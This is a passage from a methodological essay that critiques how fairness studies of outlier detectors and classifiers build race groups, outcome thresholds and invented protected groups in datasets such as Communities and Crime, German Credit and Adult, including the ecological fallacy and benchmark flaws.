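The exact Asian share is unknown because of the cap. It must be at least 16% to reach 1.00, and at most about 27%, because white and Black residents make up 73% of the city. (The Hispanic figure overlaps with the others because the census records race and Hispanic origin separately.) White residents therefore outnumber Asian residents by more than two to one, but the rule would label South Pasadena as Asian because 1.00 is the largest of the four scaled values.

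South Pasadena is not unusual. In a town with only white and Asian residents, the scaled Asian value would exceed the scaled white value whenever the town was less than about 87% white. In a town with only white and Black residents, the threshold would be about 71%, so a town that was 70% white and 30% Black would count as Black.

Liu and colleagues do not state which version they compared, but it was probably the scaled one. They link to that release, their inliers and outliers add up to its 1,994 rows, and they cut the crime rate at 0.5, which makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 1. They could have taken the race percentages from the unscaled release and matched them to these rows, but they don't mention doing so.

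The choice of version would greatly change the groups. At least three-quarters of the communities are about 76% white or more, so with real percentages almost all would be in the white group. The Asian group would be nearly empty, because the average community is 2.7% Asian and the highest share is 57%. The scaled comparison would instead fill the Asian group with places like South Pasadena. This matters for the result because the paper's group measure compares every pair of groups and weights each pair equally. With four groups there are six pairs, and the Asian group is in three of them, however few communities it contains.

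Using real percentages would not fix every problem with the rule, because the Hispanic column overlaps with the race columns. In a town where 60% of residents are Hispanic and 75% are white, many people belong to both groups. The rule would label the town white using the real percentages and Hispanic using the scaled ones. The Hispanic label arguably describes the town better, even though it comes from an invalid comparison.

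None of this invalidates the paper's claim about its method, because the groups are well-defined sets of rows and we can still measure whether the correction narrows the difference in their average outlier scores. But the group names can mislead readers, since a result that appears to show how a detector treats Asian communities may be about mostly white ones.

### Other ways to make a race group

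Most authors use only the Black column, and they have to decide how to handle its continuous values. Le Quy and colleagues label a community "black" if its scaled value is above 0.06 and "non-black" if it is below, a cutoff they attribute to earlier papers by Kamishima and colleagues and by Kamiran and colleagues.

Another option is to keep the protected attributes as numbers, with no cutoff. Following a 2018 paper by Komiyama and colleagues, fairml does this for the Black share and the foreign-born share. A method can then limit how much of the variation in its predictions is related to these shares.

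*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of crime prediction in Bristol, England, uses a different rule. It splits areas at the midpoint between the lowest and highest share of a group. The study did not apply this rule to Communities and Crime, where its effect would depend on which release of the data was used.

| Rule | Cut in the scaled column | Actual Black share at the cut | Resulting groups |
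|---|---|---|---|
| Le Quy and colleagues | 0.06 | About 3% | 1,038 "black" and 956 "non-black" communities |
| Liu and colleagues | None (largest of four columns) | Varies | Four groups, sizes not given |
| fairml | None (share kept as a number) | Not applicable | No groups; 1,969 communities |
| Midpoint rule of Bo and colleagues, scaled release | 0.50 | About 26% | Fewer than 500 communities in the high group |
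| Midpoint rule of Bo and colleagues, unscaled release | 0.93 | About 48% | Fewer still in the high group |

The number of communities classed as "Black" can fall from 1,038 to under 500 without any change in the data. The cutoff is the column's midpoint, which moves because the maximum is 52% in the scaled column and 97% in the real one.

The cut at 0.06 is the median of the column, so the two groups are nearly equal in size and neither is too small to measure. But it puts a community in the "black" group once about 3% of its residents are Black. Three-quarters of all the communities, roughly 1,496, have a Black share of about 12% or less, and only 956 of these are in the "non-black" group. The other 540 or so make up more than half of the "black" group, so most communities labeled "black" are at most about 12% Black.

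Le Quy and colleagues overlook this when they interpret the groups. Of the 122 communities they class as high-crime, 115 are in the "black" group, and they describe these as "dominated by" Black people. The count shows only that 115 of the 122 communities with the highest recorded crime were at least about 3% Black. Some probably were majority Black, but the cutoff doesn't show how many.

Keeping the share as a number avoids this problem and is probably the best default for a method that can handle continuous attributes. But the scaled table still caps the share, so a community that is 53% Black has the same value as one that is 97% Black, and a method cannot use the difference. The unscaled release also avoids the cap.

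### A gap between places and a gap between people

Even if a researcher used the original percentages and a sensible cut, the result would still be about places. In the scaled table, the correlation between the Black share of a community and its violent crime rate is 0.63, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It doesn't follow that Black people commit more violent crime or suffer more of it. Inferring something about individuals from data on the areas they live in is known as the ecological fallacy.

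Suppose two towns each have 1,000 residents, all of whom belong to either group X or group Y. In Northtown, 10% of residents belong to X, and 19 residents committed a violent crime last year. In Southtown, 40% belong to X, and 48 residents committed one. A table of communities would contain only these four numbers, which are consistent with very different splits of the offenders between X and Y.

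| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents in X | 10% | 40% |
| Offenders per 1,000 residents | 19 | 48 |
| First possibility: offenders in X | 1 of 100 (1%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| First possibility: offenders in Y | 18 of 900 (2%) | 36 of 600 (6%) |
| Second possibility: offenders in X | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Second possibility: offenders in Y | 9 of 900 (1%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) |

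In the first case, members of X in each town are half as likely as members of Y to commit a crime. Southtown has more crime because of something that affects everyone there, such as a factory closure, and more members of X happen to live there. In the second case, members of X are far more likely to offend. Each town's total is the same in both cases, so no analysis of the totals can distinguish them, however many towns it covers.

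A researcher can try to narrow the possibilities by adjusting for other differences between the communities, many of which are recorded in the table. The crime rate has a correlation of 0.52 with the share of people in poverty, 0.50 with unemployment and −0.74 with the share of children who live with two parents. The last of these is stronger than its correlation with the Black share. But these columns are also averages for whole communities. Adjusting for them gives a better comparison of communities, but it does not establish facts about individuals, such as whether the people who were poor were the ones who committed crimes or the ones who were victims.

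Among the communities in the table, those with a higher Black share of the population tended to have more recorded violent crime in 1995. This correlation is real, but using it to draw conclusions about individual people is the ecological fallacy.

### Crime prediction in Bristol

Bo and colleagues recently used the same kind of data. They combined Bristol City Council figures for the city's 34 wards (local election areas), with crime data from 2016/17 to 2022/23 and race and religion data from the 2021 census. They trained several models to predict the rate of each type of crime in each ward, then compared the size of the errors in wards with high and low shares of a given group.

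The models were accurate overall. When trained on data up to 2021 and tested on 2022, the four better models had average errors between 3.5 and 5.3 crimes per 1,000 residents. But the errors were larger in wards with fewer white residents and in wards with more residents from ethnic minorities. The largest gap was between wards with high and low shares of Chinese residents, where the average error differed by 12 to 20 crimes per 1,000 residents, depending on the model.

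They then tried four standard corrections, including duplicating rows from the smaller group and giving those rows more weight in training. Only nine of the combinations they report reduced a gap by more than 25%. They conclude that the unfairness comes from the data, and cite historical bias, changes in policy, the pandemic and the delay between censuses.

The Chinese gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that crime is hard to predict in a city centre, whoever lives there. The Chinese share is below 1% in most wards but 7.6% in Central, so the midpoint rule puts the cut at around 4%, and the high group consists of Central and few other wards, if any. Central is in the middle of the city, where many people come to work, shop and go out. These visitors raise its crime rate per resident, which is consistent with the FBI's caution about US communities, and errors tend to be large where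 rates are high.

This would also explain why the corrections did so little. Duplicating the rows for Central gives a model more copies of the same place, but no other places with a similar population to learn from. The study's 2,481 rows come from only 34 wards, and each ward's census figures are the same every year, so the dataset has at most 34 different values of the Chinese share.

Another of their experiments fits both explanations. They removed all the race and religion columns and retrained the models. With one model, the gap for the Chinese share barely changed, from 13.4 to 13.5. They argue that other columns, such as those on jobs and school pupils, indirectly carry the same information about race. That may be so, but if the models predict poorly for Central because it is a city centre, removing the race columns would not reduce the gap either.

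Bo and colleagues also describe results about places as if they were about people. In an experiment that combines race and religion, they report that "Africa individuals" experience the highest error rates, although the models make no predictions about individuals. They use wards with high shares of both African and Muslim residents to represent African Muslims, but such a ward could have many African Christians and many Muslims from South Asia, and no African Muslims.

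### What area data can show

Some decisions are about areas. A council may use a crime forecast to decide how many officers to send to each ward, and a bad forecast then affects the whole ward. The ward is the right unit of analysis for such a decision, so it is legitimate to say that a model's errors are larger in wards with more Chinese residents. A council would have good reason to investigate such a pattern before relying on the forecasts.

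Area data can support statements about the average error each group of people is exposed to, because everyone in a ward is subject to the same forecast. Suppose a model's average error is 10 in one ward and 2 in another. If 60% of a minority group's members live in the first ward and the rest live in the second, their average exposure is 6.8 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2). If 40% of everyone else lives in the first ward, their average is 5.2. The gap between the groups is 1.6, compared with 8 between the wards. The calculation avoids the ecological fallacy because it requires only the number of people from each group in each ward. It also needs no threshold between high and low areas, and a tiny group in an unusual ward cannot dominate the result.

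The same calculation is possible with the unscaled release of Communities and Crime, which has actual populations and percentages. It would show whether a model overestimated crime more in the average Black resident's community than in the average white resident's. That could matter if police used the model to allocate patrols. The result would still describe reported crime in 1995, with many Midwestern communities missing, and it could not show who committed the crimes or how the police treated anyone.

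## Turning an outcome into an outlier label

The outcome in Communities and Crime is a number, the violent crime rate, but many fairness methods need two classes. Fabris and colleagues list nine papers on fair regression, which can use the rate as a number, and seven on fair classification, which must split it at a threshold. To test outlier detectors, Liu and colleagues label a community an outlier if its scaled crime rate is above 0.5, and a borrower in German Credit an outlier if the loan went bad.

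Calling an outcome an outlier changes its meaning, because a row with that outcome need not be unusual. The detector isn't given the crime rate. It scores communities on features like income and housing, so a very rich suburb or a college town may get a high score. If that community has little violent crime, the evaluation counts the high score as a mistake. AUC therefore measures whether unusual communities happen to be violent ones.

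The outlier label affects only some fairness measures. Liu and colleagues measure the demographic parity gap by comparing the groups' average outlier scores, which their detectors compute without labels. Moving the crime cutoff would therefore leave that gap unchanged, but it would change the AUC and how much the AUC appears to fall when the gap narrows. The cutoff can also change measures that use the label directly, such as the equal opportunity gap.

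### Where to cut the crime rate

A scaled value of 0.5 corresponds to about 1,220 violent crimes per 100,000 residents. In the unscaled release, the rate has a mean of about 589 and a standard deviation of about 615. The scale should therefore reach 1.00 at about 2,430, which is the mean plus three standard deviations, and 0.5 is half of that. The same conversion puts the median rate of 374 at 0.15, which matches the scaled column. An "outlier" is thus a community with more than about twice the average rate.

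Other papers split the same column at different thresholds. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), which looks for unfairness in combinations of groups, sets the threshold at the 70th percentile, so about 30% of communities count as high-crime. Le Quy and colleagues cite that paper for their threshold, but they use a scaled value of 0.7, which only 6.1% of communities exceed. They appear to have mistaken the percentile for a scaled value.

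| Source | Cut | Crimes per 100,000 at the cut | Communities above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* | 70th percentile | Below 1,220 | About 600 (30%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Scaled value of 0.5 | About 1,220 | 277 (13.9%) |
| Le Quy and colleagues | Scaled value of 0.7 | About 1,700 | 122 (6.1%) |

None of these cutoffs marks a natural break between ordinary and extraordinary places. A town of 23,000 people, about the median size, reaches the 0.5 cutoff with 280 violent crimes in a year. If crimes occurred independently at a constant underlying rate, that count would typically vary by about 17 from year to year, or 0.03 on the scale. A town at 0.49 could easily become an outlier the following year with no change in its underlying rate. A town at 0.51 also gets the same label as one with three times as much crime.

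### Are bad loans unusual?

German Credit's outcome already has two classes, so it needs no cutoff. But outlier detection generally relies on outliers being rare and having different features from the other records, and it is doubtful that bad loans meet either condition.

Bad credit risks make up 30% of the German Credit table only because the compilers oversampled them. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) suggest sorting detection tasks into three bands by their share of anomalies, with the highest band starting at 5%.

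The evidence on features comes from Song, Li and Liu (2021), in *Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection*, who ran 18 detectors on German Credit. The AUCs ranged from 0.475 to 0.589, so bad loans are slightly unusual at most. (The paper's list of datasets gives "good credit" as the outlier class, but also gives its share as 30%, so this is probably a slip.)

The number of bad loans may be part of the reason. If bad loans resemble each other, each one has many similar rows nearby and does not look isolated. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, measured this kind of effect on 47 other datasets. A simple detector that scores each row by its distance to its nearest neighbours had an average AUC of 0.851 when its reference data contained only normal rows, and 0.739 when anomalies were mixed in.

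A weak label also makes fairness results hard to interpret. Song and colleagues measure fairness partly by the difference between the highest and lowest group AUC. A detector that assigned scores at random would have almost no gap, because its AUC would be about 0.5 in every group. On German Credit, their method had the smallest gap of the 18 methods, at 0.067, with an AUC of 0.559. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF), an older method, had a gap of 0.118 and an AUC of 0.589. The newer method may be fairer, but some of its advantage could come from its scores being closer to random.

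### How papers on fair detection made their labels

Song and colleagues used seven other datasets, whose outliers included students with a final grade of 6 or less, underweight people and people who had taken a drug in the past week. Their method compresses each row with a neural network and scores it by its distance from the nearest cluster of similar rows. They train a second network to predict each row's group from the compressed version, and they train the first to make that prediction harder.

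In Adult and one other dataset, the outliers are people who earn more than $50,000. On Adult, 13 of the 18 detectors scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Those detectors evidently tended to rank high earners as less anomalous than everyone else.

In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) also treat high earners as outliers. They motivate their detector with cases where a flag leads to a police stop or an audit. In ordinary fairness research on Adult, a prediction of high income usually stands for a benefit such as access to credit. Calling high earners outliers turns the same prediction into a reason for suspicion, so the group that gets it more often is disadvantaged instead of favoured.

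| Data | Outliers | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | People earning over $50,000 | Women |
| Credit card clients in Taiwan | Clients behind on payments | Aged 25 or under |
| Tweets | Abusive tweets | Tweets in African-American dialect |
| Images on web pages | Advertisements | Assigned at random |

The tweets came without any record of who wrote them, so the group is inferred. A language model estimated each tweet's dialect, and Shekhar and colleagues used only tweets classified with more than 70% confidence. This probably makes the two groups more distinct than they would be on Twitter as a whole.

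They then sampled the rows so that outliers made up about 5% of each dataset and the larger group was four times the size of the smaller one. They also made the outlier rate the same in both groups in the first three datasets. This removed a real difference from Adult, where about 11% of women earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of everyone.

Equal base rates matter because FAIROD tries to flag the same share of each group, which lowers accuracy when the base rates differ. Suppose a dataset has 800 men and 200 women, and the true outliers are 48 of the men and 2 of the women. A detector that flags 50 people at equal rates must flag 40 men and 10 women, so it will miss at least eight male outliers and wrongly flag at least eight women. Shekhar and colleagues report that their method loses little or no accuracy, but in these three datasets a detector could flag both groups at equal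 rates without losing any.

The design does fit its intended problem, a detector that flags a minority too often when its members are no more likely to be true outliers. On the tweets, the uncorrected detector flagged 3.7% of the larger group and 10.2% of the smaller one. With FAIROD, the rates were 4.9% and 5.3%, and the AUC hardly changed. On the credit card data, however, the rates went from 4.5% and 6.4% to 4.7% and 6.6%, so the gap stayed almost the same.

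Removing some of the outliers probably also makes the rest easier to find. Both papers tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row and then tries to rebuild it. Rows that it rebuilds badly get a high score.

| Data | AUC with outliers at their original share (Song and colleagues) | AUC with outliers at 5%, by group (Shekhar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.473 (24% outliers) | 0.634 and 0.645 |
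| Credit card clients | 0.604 (22% outliers) | 0.738 and 0.751 |

A detector that does worse than guessing on one version of Adult is moderately useful on another, even though high earners are the outliers in both. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the two teams also prepared the columns and built their networks differently.

Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, avoided outlier labels because they found no public data with labels made by people. Their method, FairLOF, adapts LOF, which gives a row a high outlier score if its neighbourhood is sparser than those of its neighbours. Members of a small group can get high scores because few similar people are nearby, so FairLOF adjusts the distances between groups to compensate.

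The measure of FairLOF's quality was how far its list of outliers agreed with LOF's. On the Adult dataset, each method listed 500 people. At one setting the lists shared about 472 people, and replacing the other 28 brought the mix of groups on the list about a third closer to the mix in the data.

This approach avoids treating high earners as outliers, but it uses the original detector as the standard. If LOF wrongly flagged someone from a minority and FairLOF corrected the mistake, the correction would count as a loss of quality.

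### Moving the income threshold

The clearest evidence that the choice of threshold can drive a fairness result comes from ordinary classifiers. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult dataset to its source, a 1994 supplement to the US Current Population Survey, and rebuilt it with people's actual incomes, so they could set the income threshold anywhere. The usual threshold of $50,000 was high for the time, when the median income was $26,000. It fell at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women.

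Such a high threshold makes a model look better for the groups with fewer high earners. A standard model trained on Adult was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. Guessing that nobody earned over $50,000 would be right for about 76%, 88% and 89%, respectively. Although the model is more accurate for Black people and women, it improves on that guess by less than 4 points for either group, compared with about 9 points overall.

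Ding and colleagues then varied the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, training a new model at each value. The demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps both changed substantially. Some of the change in demographic parity is unavoidable, because men and women must have similar base rates when nearly everyone passes the threshold or hardly anyone does.

They also tested three corrections: one that transforms the data before training, one that constrains the training itself and one that adjusts the decisions afterwards. Removing a gap reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Testing a method only at the usual threshold can therefore understate how much accuracy it would lose at a threshold close to the median. *Where to Intervene?* splits another income table at the median, so it may be a harder test.

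When the constrained training enforced demographic parity, it also left an equal opportunity gap that grew steadily as the threshold rose. A researcher who ranked methods by that gap would rate this one worse at $50,000 than at $25,000. At the highest thresholds, there were so few high earners that the uncertainty made methods hard to compare. The Portuguese bank data discussed earlier provides more direct evidence that rankings can change, although the set-ups compared there differed in more than the cutoff.

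### What anomaly-detection benchmarks measure

Researchers who work on outlier detection without a fairness aim, and who usually call outliers "anomalies", have run into similar problems with labels. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MACRODATA*, distinguish semantic anomalies, which are events such as fraud or a fault, from statistical outliers, which are rows that deviate from the rest. A bad loan is closer to a semantic anomaly, since a lender cares about it whether or not the borrower looks unusual. Detectors are designed to find statistical outliers, so a benchmark that uses bad loans as outliers assumes that bad loans also deviate from the rest of the data.

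Much of their criticism concerns ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets used in most papers on tabular detection. They argue that its outliers mostly resemble random noise spread across many columns, which favours simple distance-based methods. Some of its datasets are so easy that most detectors exceed an AUC of 0.9. On others, detectors often stay below 0.6, which they consider unrealistically pessimistic. German Credit would belong in the second group, since none of the 18 detectors reached 0.6 on it.

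Röchner and colleagues tested how simple a detector can be and still do well on ADBench. Their rule calculates the share of a row's columns in which its value is among the lowest or highest 5%. It came second of five methods, ahead of two that use neural networks, although its differences from the others were not statistically significant. The rule would miss an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither of its coordinates is extreme. Doing well on such a benchmark may therefore show only that a method finds extreme values.

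Duplicated rows cause another problem. In *When Identical Rows Disagree*, Deng (2026) searched 690 public datasets from the *MACRODATA* collection for exact copies.

| Finding | Datasets (of 690) |
|---|---|
| The same row appears in both training and test data | 355 |
| Identical rows have different labels | 147 |
| An anomaly in the test data is identical to a normal row in the training data | 137 |

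No detector can separate identical rows with different labels, because it has to give them the same score. This held the best possible AUC below 0.99 in only 29 of the datasets. Counting each distinct row once, instead of counting every copy, made a difference more often. It changed AUC by at least 0.05 on between 50 and 61 datasets, depending on the detector. Deng does not treat all duplicates as errors, since 500 identical rows might be 500 real transactions, but it is often impossible to tell from the data whether they are.

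Bershtman and Cohen found that ADBench's official code duplicates rows in its twelve smallest datasets before splitting them into training and test data, so most test rows in those datasets have a copy in the training data. A test row with a copy is at distance zero from a training row, which makes it look more normal than it should. This affects both normal rows and anomalies, so this kind of leak can raise or lower the AUC.

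Repeated rows could distort a fairness measure in the same way. If one member of a small group had a high outlier score and appeared 20 times, the repeats alone would raise the group's average score.

### Checking an outlier label

A researcher can test an outlier label before running any fairness method. The first step is to repeat the analysis at several cuts, since a conclusion that holds at only one cut can't be extended to the others. It is safest to define each cut by the share of rows above it, such as 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%. This avoids confusing a percentile with a scaled value and makes the results comparable between the two releases of Communities and Crime.

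A paper should also report each group's base rate for every cut, because gaps in percentage points are hard to compare between cuts without them. With the cut and groups of Le Quy and colleagues, 115 of the 1,038 "black" communities are high-crime (11.1%), against 7 of the 956 others (0.7%). The gap is only about 10 points, but the first rate is 15 times the second, and the gap is close to the largest this cut allows. Only 122 communities are above the line, so even if all of them were in the "black" group, the gap would be 11.8 points. With the cut at the 70th percentile, it could reach 58 points.

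The researcher can check whether the labelled outliers are unusual by running a few ordinary detectors without any fairness correction, along with the extreme-value rule of Röchner and colleagues. Identical rows should go on the same side of the train-test split. If every AUC is close to 0.5, the outliers are not unusual in any way those detectors can pick up, and a small gap between groups is weak evidence of fairness. The researcher can then train a classifier on the labels. If it predicts them well, the columns contain information about the outcome, and the data would be better suited to testing classifiers. If it fails too, the columns may have little to do with the outcome.

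## Assigning invented protected groups to data that records none

Many of the standard tables for testing outlier detectors come with outlier labels, so researchers don't have to create labels by splitting an outcome in two. But these tables often have no column for a protected attribute. Liu and colleagues tested a fairness correction on eight tables, and for six of them they invented the protected groups and decided which rows to put in each. They do not explain how they decided, though the meaning of the results on those six tables depends on it.

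### How the correction works

An outlier ensemble combines the scores of several detectors, because detectors tend to make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues use 18 detectors. Six are versions of LOF, the detector that FairLOF adapts, and five measure how far a row is from its nearest neighbours. The other seven are isolation forests, which split the data at random and give a high score to any row that ends up alone after only a few splits. All scores run from 0 to 1.

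An ordinary ensemble method, which ignores the groups, first combines the 18 scores for each row into one target score. Liu and colleagues try two such methods. One takes the highest of the 18 scores, and the other averages a selection of detectors that differ from one another. Their correction then replaces the target with a new score, which is a weighted sum of the same 18 scores. Every row gets the same weights, and the method picks the weights that minimise

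distance from the target + α × bias

where α is a number that sets how much fairness counts.

The distance adds up the squared differences between the new scores and the target scores. Rows with high target scores count up to about 2.7 times as much as the lowest-scoring rows, because a detector's usefulness depends mostly on the rows it ranks highest. Closeness to the target is a substitute for accuracy, since a detector in use has no labels to check its accuracy against.

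The bias is the square of the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' average scores. If one group averages 0.40 and another 0.30, the gap is 0.10 and the bias is 0.01. With more than two groups, the method averages the squared gaps over all pairs. Liu and colleagues also try a measure of individual fairness, which compares single rows from different groups and penalises score differences more heavily when the rows have similar features.

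### The eight datasets and the results

| Dataset | Outliers | Inliers | Outlier share | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 277 | 1,717 | 13.9% | 4, from the race columns |
| German Credit | 300 | 700 | 30.0% | 4, from sex and marital status |
| Thyroid disease | 534 | 6,666 | 7.4% | 2, invented |
| Fetal heart readings | 176 | 1,655 | 9.6% | 2, invented |
| Japanese vowels | 50 | 1,406 | 3.4% | 3, invented |
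| Breast cancer | 239 | 444 | 35.0% | 3, invented |
| Mammography | 260 | 10,923 | 2.3% | 4, invented |
| Diabetes | 268 | 500 | 34.9% | 4, invented |

The groups in the first two datasets come from recorded columns, although the largest-group rule and the faulty codes for sex cause problems. For the other six, Liu and colleagues say only that rows were "sampled into different groups to induce bias". They describe the groups in the thyroid and fetal heart data as ethnic, although neither dataset records ethnicity. They give no group sizes or base rates for any of the six.

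The first of their three main results is that bias fell as they raised α, while the distance from the target grew. This had to happen whatever the groups were, even if they were the odd-numbered and even-numbered rows. Suppose the best weights for a high α had more bias than the best weights for a low α. They could only be best at the high α if they also kept the scores closer to the target. But then they would also be better at the low α, where bias counts for less, so the low-α weights would not be the best there.

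Second, AUC usually fell as the bias fell. The clearest exception was the breast cancer data, where AUC rose as the group bias fell. Liu and colleagues explain that the targets were poor to begin with. The two ensemble methods had AUCs of 0.7696 and 0.8954 on that dataset, while a plain average of the detectors reached 0.9784. Moving away from a bad target can improve detection, so the apparent trade-off between fairness and AUC depends partly on how good the target was.

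In their third result, Liu and colleagues say that the extra weight on high-scoring rows lowers the "cost of fairness", which they define as the reduction in bias divided by the loss of AUC. By that formula, a method that removes 0.02 of bias for a 0.01 loss of AUC has a cost of 2, and a method that removes only 0.01 for the same loss has a cost of 1. The worse method gets the lower figure, yet they count lower figures as better. Their conclusion may stand if they printed the fraction upside down, but if they printed it correctly, their results favour the version without the extra weight.

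### Smaller scores, smaller gaps

Another weakness of the bias measure, which affects all eight datasets, is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score cuts the measure to a quarter, because the measure squares the gap between the group averages. AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the rows. A bank that inspected the 50 highest scores would still inspect the same people.

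The correction can exploit this because its 18 weights don't have to add up to one. The effect is easiest to see with a single detector whose scores are also the target. The best the method can do is to multiply every score by

A / (A + αd²)

where d is the gap between the two group averages and A is the weighted sum of the squared scores. As α rises, this multiplier falls from 1 towards 0. The measured bias disappears, although the ranking never changes.

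With 18 detectors, the method can also shift weight from one detector to another, which can change the ranking. That must have happened in these experiments, because shrinking the scores alone would not have changed AUC. But the published results don't separate the two effects, so some of the reported improvement may come from shrinking. A fairer test would use a measure that stays the same when all the scores shrink together, either the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores or the difference between the groups' average ranks.

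### Groups assigned at random

The simplest way to invent groups is to flip a coin for each row. The ensemble uses the groups to choose its weights, but it applies the same weights to every row, so a row's score depends only on its features. The coin flips are unrelated to those features and to the outlier label. On average, the two groups therefore have the same base rate, mean score and share of outliers found.

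The measured gaps will still vary by chance. The fetal heart data has 176 outliers, or about 88 in each of two equal groups. If a detector finds half of them, the standard error of the equal opportunity gap is

√(0.5 × 0.5/88 + 0.5 × 0.5/88) ≈ 0.075

A gap of 7 or 8 percentage points would therefore be unremarkable, and about one in 20 coin-flip assignments would produce a gap of more than 15 points. With equal groups, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 4 points for the thyroid data and 17 points for any two groups in the vowel data, where each group would have only 16 or 17 outliers.

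The gap in mean scores varies less by chance because it uses every row. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the gap's standard error in the fetal heart data is about 0.007. But Liu and colleagues square the gap, so a chance difference counts as bias whichever group it favours, and the measure is almost always slightly above zero. The correction would find weights that cancel the chance difference in those rows. This would look like a success because Liu and colleagues measure the bias on the same rows they use to set the weights, but reassigning the groups with new coin flips would bring a gap back.

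In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) added a random group column to real data from a large European bank. The data covered more than 500,000 online account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They repeated this ten times and trained classifiers on each version. The models were fair on average, but their fairness varied a great deal between versions when one group was much smaller than the other. In the most extreme case, the smaller group had 1% of the rows and therefore only about 50 of the frauds in the whole table.

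Liu and colleagues wanted to induce bias, so they probably did not assign the groups by a plain coin flip, which induces none on average. They could have used the outlier labels or the features instead.

### Groups assigned by label

An author creates a bias between group and label by putting a larger share of the outliers than of the inliers into one group. For example, the author might assign a random 80% of the outliers and a random 50% of the inliers in the fetal heart data to group 1.

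| | Outliers | Inliers | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 141 | 828 | 14.6% |
| Group 0 | 35 | 827 | 4.1% |

The base rates now differ by 0.105, but the outliers in group 1 are otherwise no different from those in group 0, because both are random draws from the same 176. The same goes for the inliers. Let m1 be the detector's mean score for outliers and m0 its mean score for inliers. A group with base rate r then has an expected mean score of r × m1 + (1 − r) × m0. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's leaves

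gap = (r1 − r0)(m1 − m0)

where r1 and r0 are the base rates of groups 1 and 0. If outliers score 0.6 on average and inliers 0.3, the gap is 0.105 × 0.3, or about 0.031.

The first factor comes from the percentages chosen when assigning the groups. If 60% of the outliers had gone to group 1 instead of 80%, the gap would have been about 0.010. The second factor measures how well the detector separates outliers from inliers, so a better detector looks less fair.

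| Detector | Mean score of outliers | Mean score of inliers | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The example | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| Better | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.063 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.105 |

All four detectors have a true equal opportunity gap of zero, because a detector without access to the randomly assigned groups will, on average, find the same share of outliers in each. The gap measured in a single assignment would vary even more than with coin-flip groups, because group 0 has only 35 outliers. If the detector finds half the outliers, the standard error would be about 9 points.

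The way the groups were assigned therefore creates the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The squared gap in the example is 0.011 × (m1 − m0)², so penalizing the difference between the groups amounts to penalizing the difference between outliers and inliers. The correction is supposed to work without labels, but the group column gives it partial information about them, which it uses to bring the scores of outliers and inliers closer together. It can reduce the expected gap to zero only by giving both the same average score.

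AUC does not have to fall at every step, because it depends on the order of the scores rather than their averages. An ensemble with a smaller difference between the average outlier and inlier scores can still rank more outliers above inliers if its scores vary less. The breast cancer result is therefore compatible with assignment by label.

The conflict also affects decisions based on a threshold. Flagging both groups at the same rate, as with FAIROD, forces errors when their base rates differ. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that the two groups' combined error then has a minimum. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. For these two groups, that is just over 5%, however good the detector is.

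Pombal and colleagues' experiments support the result for equal opportunity. When they gave one group two or four times the fraud rate of the other, the models wrongly flagged more honest people in that group and missed fewer of its frauds. Hiding the group column from the models balanced both error rates. The ensemble's detectors never see the group column, so if groups were assigned by label, the correction would have no difference in error rates to remove.

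### Groups assigned by features

An author can also define a group as a region of the data. In the fetal heart data, for example, readings with a heart rate above some value could form one group. Grouping rows by their outlier scores would also fit this definition, because the scores depend only on the features.

This assignment can produce real differences in error rates. Suppose each of the two groups has 88 outliers. Those with a fast heart rate are far from all the other rows, while those with a slow one look much like healthy readings. A detector might find 80% of the fast group's outliers and 40% of the slow group's. That 40-point gap is about six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

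Of the three ways, it is also the only one that reproduces the problem FairLOF addresses, where members of a small group look unusual merely because the group is small. Rows in a randomly chosen 1% have as many similar rows nearby as other rows do. Rows in a small, sparsely populated region of the data have fewer, so they tend to get high scores whether or not they are true outliers. An ensemble may help, because some of its detectors may handle that region better than others, and the correction can give those detectors more weight.

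When groups are assigned by a feature, the choice of feature matters as much as the percentages do when groups are assigned by label. *FACT* (2020), which studies conflicts between fairness measures, uses simulated data with two features and assigns groups in two ways, by coin flip and by the sign of the first feature. The first feature is strongly related to the outcome, so splitting on its sign produces very different base rates, about 76% and 20% if the two outcomes are equally common overall. A gap measured on such groups mixes the effect of the base rates with any difference in how well the model works. To separate the two, an author has to choose a region where the base rate is close to the average.

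Pombal and colleagues kept the invented groups' sizes and fraud rates equal, and added two features that made fraud easy to recognise in one group but not in the other. The models raised more false alarms and missed more fraud in the harder group. Hiding the group column widened the gap in false alarms, although it had fixed the problem when only the fraud rates differed. Random forests had been the fairest models when the group was linked directly to the label, but here they were the least fair. A ranking of methods on one kind of invented group may therefore be wrong for another.

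### Which of the paper's conclusions survive

Liu and colleagues' wording fits assigning groups by label, by features, or by some mixture of the two. Their results don't show which they used, because AUC could fall with the bias in either case. The table shows what their conclusions for the six datasets would mean under each assignment.

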